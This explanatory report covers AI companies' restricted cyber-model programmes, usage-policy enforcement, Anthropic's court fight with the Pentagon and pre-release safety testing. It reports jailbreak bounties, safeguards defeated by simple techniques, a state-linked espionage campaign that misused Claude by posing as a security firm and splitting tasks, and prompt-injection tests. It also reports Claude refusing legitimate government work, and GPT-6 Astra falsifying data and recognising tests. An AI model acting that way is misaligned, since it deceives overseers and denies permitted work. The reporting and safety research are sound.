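On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

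The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that hides the details but lets anyone check later that the company had them.

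In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week later, OpenAI instead restricted only GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to do more of it, such as analysing a program without seeing its source code. OpenAI considered its ordinary safeguards good enough for a broad release of its current models, including GPT-5.4. It also announced that it would expand Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

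In the same month, OpenAI applied trusted access to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it offered only to approved customers. On 7 May, two weeks after the general release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of another security model.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released one model as two products: Claude Fable 5, which was for everyone and had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which was for Glasswing partners and had some of those safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same division for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. That month OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak, its own programme for defenders. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable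 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest pair.

In April, Glasswing partners had a model that nobody else could buy. By November, any paying customer could use the same underlying model as the partners, but selected users had fewer restrictions.

### How one model becomes two products

Fable's safeguards are mainly classifiers. If a Fable 5 user pastes in code and asks for a working exploit, a classifier flags the request, and an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic tells the user about the switch. A Glasswing partner who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from the stronger model.

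The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic can turn off each one independently. For instance, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on.

Fable and Mythos are nearly the same outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic charges nothing extra for the less restricted version.

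At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected far more than others. Anthropic had at first set Fable 5 to pass most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist would have seen that model constantly, even though a novelist may never see it. The company admitted that the safeguards were stricter than it would like and later changed the biology ones to reduce false alarms.

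The design's weakness is that every Fable customer is using a model with Mythos's abilities, and only the safeguards block access to them. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much.

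With OpenAI's fine-tuned models, more of the difference between what vetted customers and other users get is in the model itself. GPT-5.4-Cyber has been trained to behave differently from GPT-5.4, so jailbreaking GPT-5.4 would not give an attacker everything that vetted customers have. But OpenAI also gives many vetted users its ordinary models with looser safeguards, so the two companies' methods overlap.

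### Who gets in, and how

Glasswing began as a list of organisations that Anthropic picked. In October 2026 the company replaced the list with a three-tier application process, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members move to the top tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | None by default; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
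| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | 25 | None |

A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for the lowest tier if she has a paid account. She shows a passport or other photo ID, perhaps takes a live selfie, and describes her work. If Anthropic approves her, Claude can help her confirm that a suspected flaw is real. To develop exploits as a regular part of her work, she would need the second tier and would have to apply through an organisation.

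Organisations face more checks. A company with its own team of testers must show evidence of its security programme, such as a current certificate, and of the team's experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the system being tested approves each test in advance. A security firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one can submit a set of other documents, but it must have been registered for at least a year.

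Anthropic also asks organisations how they protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access. Even in the lowest tier, organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement that these controls are in place.

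Approval relaxes only the safeguards against hacking, and only as far as the tier allows. Every tier still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Using the model on behalf of clients requires separate approval. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do and can narrow or withdraw their access.

OpenAI's programme works similarly. Individuals can take an automated identity check, and those who want the most permissive models must provide more evidence that they are defenders. OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. It may also limit access for customers who don't want it to keep their data.

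These checks are much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. A real security firm can employ a dishonest tester, and a written project description is easy to fake, so the monitoring matters at least as much as the application form.

### How much time does this buy?

Anthropic justified Glasswing by arguing that other models would soon have the same abilities, possibly in the hands of people who would not restrict them. Early access gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can use an equally capable model, either because the developer releases its own widely or because a rival or open-weight model catches up.

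Suppose a developer gives defenders an imaginary model called Heron on 1 March and plans to release it to everyone on 1 December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match Heron between 1 September and 1 October. Defenders would then have a head start of six to seven months, and keeping Heron restricted until December would not lengthen it. If the developer instead released Heron to everyone on 1 June without effective safeguards, the head start would be three months.

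Defenders with a six-month head start can't spend all of it looking for flaws. If it takes 90 days to confirm a flaw, write a repair and get it to most users, they must find the flaw in the first three months.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary. In July, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar conclusion. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's overall range as four to seven months, down from six to ten. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind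 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. A developer that wants to give selected users a head start in hacking capability should probably plan for four months, although it may last up to seven.

The same calculation for Mythos Preview depends on which event ended its head start.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after 7 April | Did it end the head start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | About 23 April | About 16 | Only if attackers could get past its safeguards |
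| Anthropic released Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Only if attackers could get past its safeguards |
| Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 | Yes, if GLM-5.3 was as dangerous as Mythos Preview |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, assuming Epoch AI's lag | 7 October to 7 November | 183 to 214 | Yes |

GPT-5.5 belongs in the table because AISI counted it, along with Mythos Preview, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. The case for August comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

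Epoch AI's estimate suggests a later date. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be worse on average and still be good enough to write a dangerous exploit. The ability to write such exploits is what matters to defenders, so just under five months is the more prudent figure. The first partners had several weeks more because they started before the announcement.

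This reasoning fits hacking much better than biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers. Some defences against a new virus, such as vaccines, also benefit from an early start, but they take far longer than a few months to reach everyone. In biology, trusted access is mostly a way to let legitimate researchers work while the public version stays restricted. In one test that Anthropic cites, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and that risk will remain after researchers have had access for six months.

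### What defenders did with the time

Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by early June. The figure does not show how many had been repaired, and CyberScoop, a security news site, described repairs as the bottleneck. It cited a joint report by three security organisations which expected that, for a while, attackers using AI would exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

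The clearest figures on repairs come from other products. Customers of Claude Security, which ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical and high-severity flaws by 14 April, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. These figures are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but they don't show that restricting the strongest models helps, because defenders didn't need those models to make the repairs.

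A repair can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Mozilla publishes the code of its security repairs to the Firefox browser before the updated version reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such repairs, and the model worked out the original flaws and built exploits for six recent Firefox releases. One attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The thousands of repairs from programmes like Glasswing therefore also help attackers find flaws, which leaves anyone slow to update worse off for a while.

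Some people called October's wave of serious vulnerability disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise, but also thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working. Both can be true. A successful search for old flaws would produce a rush of disclosures, and so would a rush of attacks, so the number of disclosures alone is not enough to judge whether the head start worked. That would require knowing how many flaws defenders closed before anyone exploited them, which is much harder to count.

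### Who chooses, and who waits

Trusted access gives a few AI companies great influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, with good reason, since a flaw in Windows or Chrome affects far more people than one in a small firm's payroll program. But the partners also compete with companies that were not invited, and a security firm with a better model can win customers from one without it.

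OpenAI replied that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria and automated checks to decisions by its staff. This reduces favouritism, although OpenAI still writes the criteria. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. Its October programme uses published criteria, which is an improvement on a list of partners, but Anthropic still makes the decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

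Smaller defenders have had to wait longer for access. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had about 87 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, while those on the first public list had 143. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new sectors. Hospitals and water companies are attractive targets and often slow to update their systems, so they arguably needed the extra two months more than Apple did.

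Z.ai used this complaint to promote GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported its argument that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, without a few closed-model companies controlling them. Z.ai still began with trusted access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to selected security partners on 14 August and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

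Z.ai's solution also gives attackers the same tools on the same day. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well, though as employees of a competitor they have an interest in stressing the danger. A better answer to the complaint is to make access cheaper and faster for small defenders. The companies have done some of this. The lowest tier of Anthropic's programme is open to individuals, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. However, credits don't cover salaries, and a volunteer who receives 50 new reports of flaws still has to find time to repair them.

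Other countries also depend on decisions made in the United States. All eleven outside partners named at Glasswing's launch were American. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access in June, two months later. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a European company that wants to test a power grid with that access needs both to cooperate. Neither company has offered much of a solution beyond gradually admitting more foreign organisations.

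Finally, some suspect that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way of advertising it, as critics said of GPT-2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. Anthropic benefited from the attention, but the danger was real enough to justify giving selected users a head start. The outside evidence is better than it was in 2019. AISI's tests confirmed a large jump in ability, and maintainers repaired flaws that had survived decades of human review.

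## What do usage policies forbid, and who can enforce them?

Trusted access relaxes a developer's rules for a few vetted customers. Everyone else has to follow the ordinary usage policy.

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford University, compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 different restrictions. The policies varied so much that a business using two models in one product might have to follow two sets of rules. Klyman also found that some developers used their policies to shut out competitors or whole industries, and that few disclosed much about enforcement.

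### What four developers forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, all ban the sexual exploitation of children and illegal activities such as fraud and hacking. Their policies differ more on other subjects, as these examples from versions published between December 2024 and October 2025 show.

| Developer and version | Also banned for ordinary users | Allowed under conditions | Possible exceptions |
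|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Political campaigning, real-money gambling | Tailored legal or medical advice, if a licensed professional is suitably involved | National security work that OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Sexually explicit content | Legal, medical or financial advice to consumers, if a professional reviews it and the business discloses its use of AI | Selected government customers |
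| Google, December 2024 | Pornography, tracking people without their consent | Automated decisions in areas such as employment and healthcare, if a person supervises them | Uses with educational, scientific or artistic value, or a large public benefit |
| xAI, January 2025 | Pornographic images of real people | Work in regulated industries, if the user follows their rules | Official testers of xAI's safeguards, and others with its permission |

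The conditions on legal and medical advice are easy to misread. When OpenAI reorganised its policy in October 2025, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT had stopped giving such advice, and OpenAI had to explain that nothing had changed. A tenant can still ask ChatGPT what an eviction notice means, but a company that sells tailored legal advice written by the model needs to involve a lawyer. Anthropic's condition covers only products that advise consumers, so it doesn't apply when a law firm uses Claude for its own research.

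All four companies also restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. Anthropic calls this standard across the industry, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The restriction mainly protects the developer's business, unlike a ban on fraud, which protects the public. It also has some safety value, because a rival that trains on a model's answers can copy its abilities without its safeguards.

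The largest change since Klyman's study is that permission depends more on who the user is, as in the trusted access programmes. Developers had already begun to loosen their rules for governments. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that June Anthropic began letting selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

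### From a forbidden request to a public report

If a fraudster asks a hosted model to write an email that impersonates a bank and requests customers' passwords, the model's training will probably make it refuse.

Trained refusals also stop some legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The fix depended on Anthropic knowing who the customer was and what its staff did, while the model had only the text of the prompts.

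The fraudster can exploit the same weakness by claiming that he trains bank employees to recognise phishing. A real trainer might make exactly this request, so the model may comply. A classifier may still block the request or the answer, but it has much the same difficulty telling the fraudster from a real trainer.

The developer can learn more from the account as a whole. One fake email proves little, but if the user asks for fake emails from twenty banks and then for software to send them in bulk, his explanation about training becomes hard to believe. The developer can then warn him or close his account. He may open another under a false name, so investigators also look for accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or habits. They can't monitor how he uses a model he has downloaded, and the only rules on that use may be those in the model's licence.

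Anthropic described a much more serious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

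The account review worked where the trained refusals had failed, though too late for some victims. This is probably typical of attacks by skilled people, since a model handles one task at a time and the developer can review all of them together.

The last step is a public threat report. OpenAI began publishing these in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules. The reports help other companies recognise the same groups, which often use several companies' products.

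Two such campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 had very different results. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. It used ChatGPT to forge documents that it presented as leaks, and officials had to publicly deny some of its claims. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but few people seem to have noticed the social media comments it wrote with AI.

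Both operations used ChatGPT for only part of their work. OpenAI took away a writing tool by banning the accounts, but it could not close the research centre or withdraw the articles.

### What the enforcement figures leave out

Threat reports are good evidence that developers catch some offenders, but readers can't reliably infer from them how many others developers miss. Developers choose which cases to publish, and they can't report operations they never noticed. Outsiders usually can't check these accounts because the developers hold the records.

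Anthropic also publishes regular totals of banned accounts and appeals. These are useful, but bans can rise because more people misuse the model, because the company gets better at catching them, or because it bans more innocent people. The appeal totals help only a little in detecting mistaken bans, since many people banned by mistake will go to a competitor instead of appealing.

Enforcement would be easier to judge if developers published how many bans fell under each rule, how long the offenders had been active, and how often an outsider noticed the problem first. An independent check of a random sample of flagged requests would also show how often the classifier flags requests wrongly. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's classifiers intervene doesn't separate correct interventions from mistakes. Klyman's complaint about transparency is less true than it was in 2024, but developers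 still publish far more about their successes than about their errors.

### The downgrade that users could not see

Fable 5 notified users when it switched a question about hacking to a weaker model, but not when it switched some requests about advanced AI development. A researcher who wanted help building a language model could get the weaker model's answer and believe it came from Fable 5. Anthropic had disclosed this only in Fable 5's 319-page system card.

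Researchers who found the passage objected soon after the release on 9 June 2026. Some said the restriction would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggested on X that the company with the best model should instead agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. That holds only until a rival uses the model to build a better one, but he had a point about fairness, since Anthropic was limiting other people's use of Fable 5 for the kind of work it does itself.

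The secrecy was harder to defend than the restriction. A user who knows her request was refused can rephrase it or try another company's model. If the company switches models without telling her, she may waste a day looking for an error in her own code or publish a comparison that scores the wrong model.

One advantage of a hidden safeguard is that people can't easily test ways around it if they don't know when it has been triggered. But Anthropic had described this one in its public system card, which a determined competitor would read and an ordinary customer probably would not.

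Anthropic backed down on 10 June, telling Fortune that flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic did not lift the restriction, but said that the safeguards left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company defended the restriction partly by citing its ban on building competing models and partly on national security grounds, such as preventing foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. These reasons apply to different people. A start-up in California may be a competitor but is hardly a foreign adversary, so the security argument can't justify restricting its work.

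### Two limits on military use

Individual customers can do little about a usage policy except complain or leave. The US government is a much more powerful customer, and in 2026 it tried to make Anthropic change its terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike with no person involved.

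In this case, Anthropic could take almost none of the enforcement steps described above. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software gave them, and the software could not block anything. The court found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". If an agency had broken it, Anthropic would have found out only if someone else had told it.

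In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those on surveillance and on Claude controlling lethal weapons on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The law can rely a good deal on agencies having too few analysts to read everything they collect, and a model removes that limit.

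Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

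Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

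The formal designation followed in early March. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) calls this unprecedented for an American company. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

The military meanwhile kept using Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude's role in finding and ranking targets for American strikes on Iran. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that act without a human decision, so its terms allowed much other military use.

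### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
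| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| First decision | 26 March: the judge blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote in March that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Her final ruling in August rested on the Pentagon's records, in which the only explanation for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

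Anthropic gave evidence, which went unanswered, that it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It said that to change Claude's behaviour it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

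Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* the next day that observers expected the government to fight the ruling.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had good reason to see a risk under the broader 2018 law. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

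The judges also relied on a disagreement about a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, the contractor that supplied the model. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

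The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read the word to cover a developer that shapes what its product will do, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch. But the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic could build new restrictions into each one.

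Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A company is not being subversive or deceptive when it openly tells its customer what the product may not be used for.

Her reading seems better, because the majority's is very hard to limit. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and changes this training between versions. If that counts as manipulation, they are all potential supply chain risks, and the Pentagon can choose which of them to exclude.

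The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Michael's memorandum gives some support to both courts, since he complains in it about both Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings is easier to explain as punishment, because it covered dealings that couldn't endanger a military network, such as those for a bootmaker's advertisements. But that ban was at issue only in California.

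### What rival companies accepted

By contrast, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their restrictions for government users in unclassified settings, according to Urwin. Hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a contract for classified work as well.

OpenAI said that this contract still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. On paper, its limits were therefore at least as broad as Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it had better means of enforcing its limits, because its models would run only in the cloud, it would control their safeguards, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would be involved. Katrina Mulligan, who led its national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language", because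 a model that the military can reach only through a cloud API can't be built directly into a weapon.

She was right that a technical barrier is worth more than a clause nobody can monitor. But cloud deployment does much less to prevent surveillance, which involves processing large amounts of data and can be done well through an API. OpenAI's limit on surveillance therefore depends on what its staff can see and whether they would intervene. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been rushed, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position.

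The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because the company might interfere with Claude, although Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. OpenAI had more ability to interfere, because it kept control of its safeguards while the military was using its models. The Pentagon was apparently less concerned about whether a supplier could interfere than about whether it would object.

### Who should set the limits?

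The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier adds its own conditions, the armed forces may have to follow several sets of private rules, which the companies can change.

Michael said that in a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. Even if such a call were never necessary, a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do. Government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware.

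Anthropic's best argument is that it refused to sell Claude for two uses it considered unsafe, and never tried to decide how the military fights. It knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. The Pentagon could buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic also had reason to doubt that "lawful" was a sufficient limit, because it thought surveillance law was out of date. For some classified programmes, the public may never learn how the government interprets the law.

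Accountability is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Lin accepted that it may choose its suppliers freely. It is a much weaker reason to label a company a security threat, because a company that states its terms openly and loses the contract has not taken any decision away from the government.

A law would set these limits better than either side's contract. Anthropic's clause bound only the agencies and contractors that used Claude, and the Pentagon could escape it by changing supplier. A statute would cover every model the military uses, and elected representatives would have written it. Until Congress passes one, a developer's terms may be the only specific rule about what the military can do with the developer's model, and they work better if the other leading developers insist on the same terms.

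The Washington case will partly determine whether developers dare to do so. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

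Meanwhile, the exclusion remains in force. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

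## What must a developer check before it releases a model or uses it internally?

A usage policy binds customers, so it has no effect until a model has customers. Before then, a developer's checks depend mainly on its own safety framework. Leading developers generally test what the model can do, try to break its safeguards, bring in some outside testers, decide whether to release it, and publish a system card.

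### Tests of the model and its safeguards

A developer first tests for the most harm that a capable attacker could do with the model. The ordinary product would refuse many of the tasks, so testing it would understate that harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software for helping it act. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests the model on each stage from the first idea to the release of the agent, including fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong.

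OpenAI automates most of these tests and decides in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order a slower study, such as work in a biology laboratory. It treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Other tests measure how well the safeguards hold. Even if a jailbreak works only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore gives some of its simulated attackers many attempts and counts the defence as successful only if it holds every time.

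The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, by hiding malicious instructions in material the model had to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5%, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, so Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour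 substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains.

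The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership then decides and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Outside experts may advise but have no vote under the framework.

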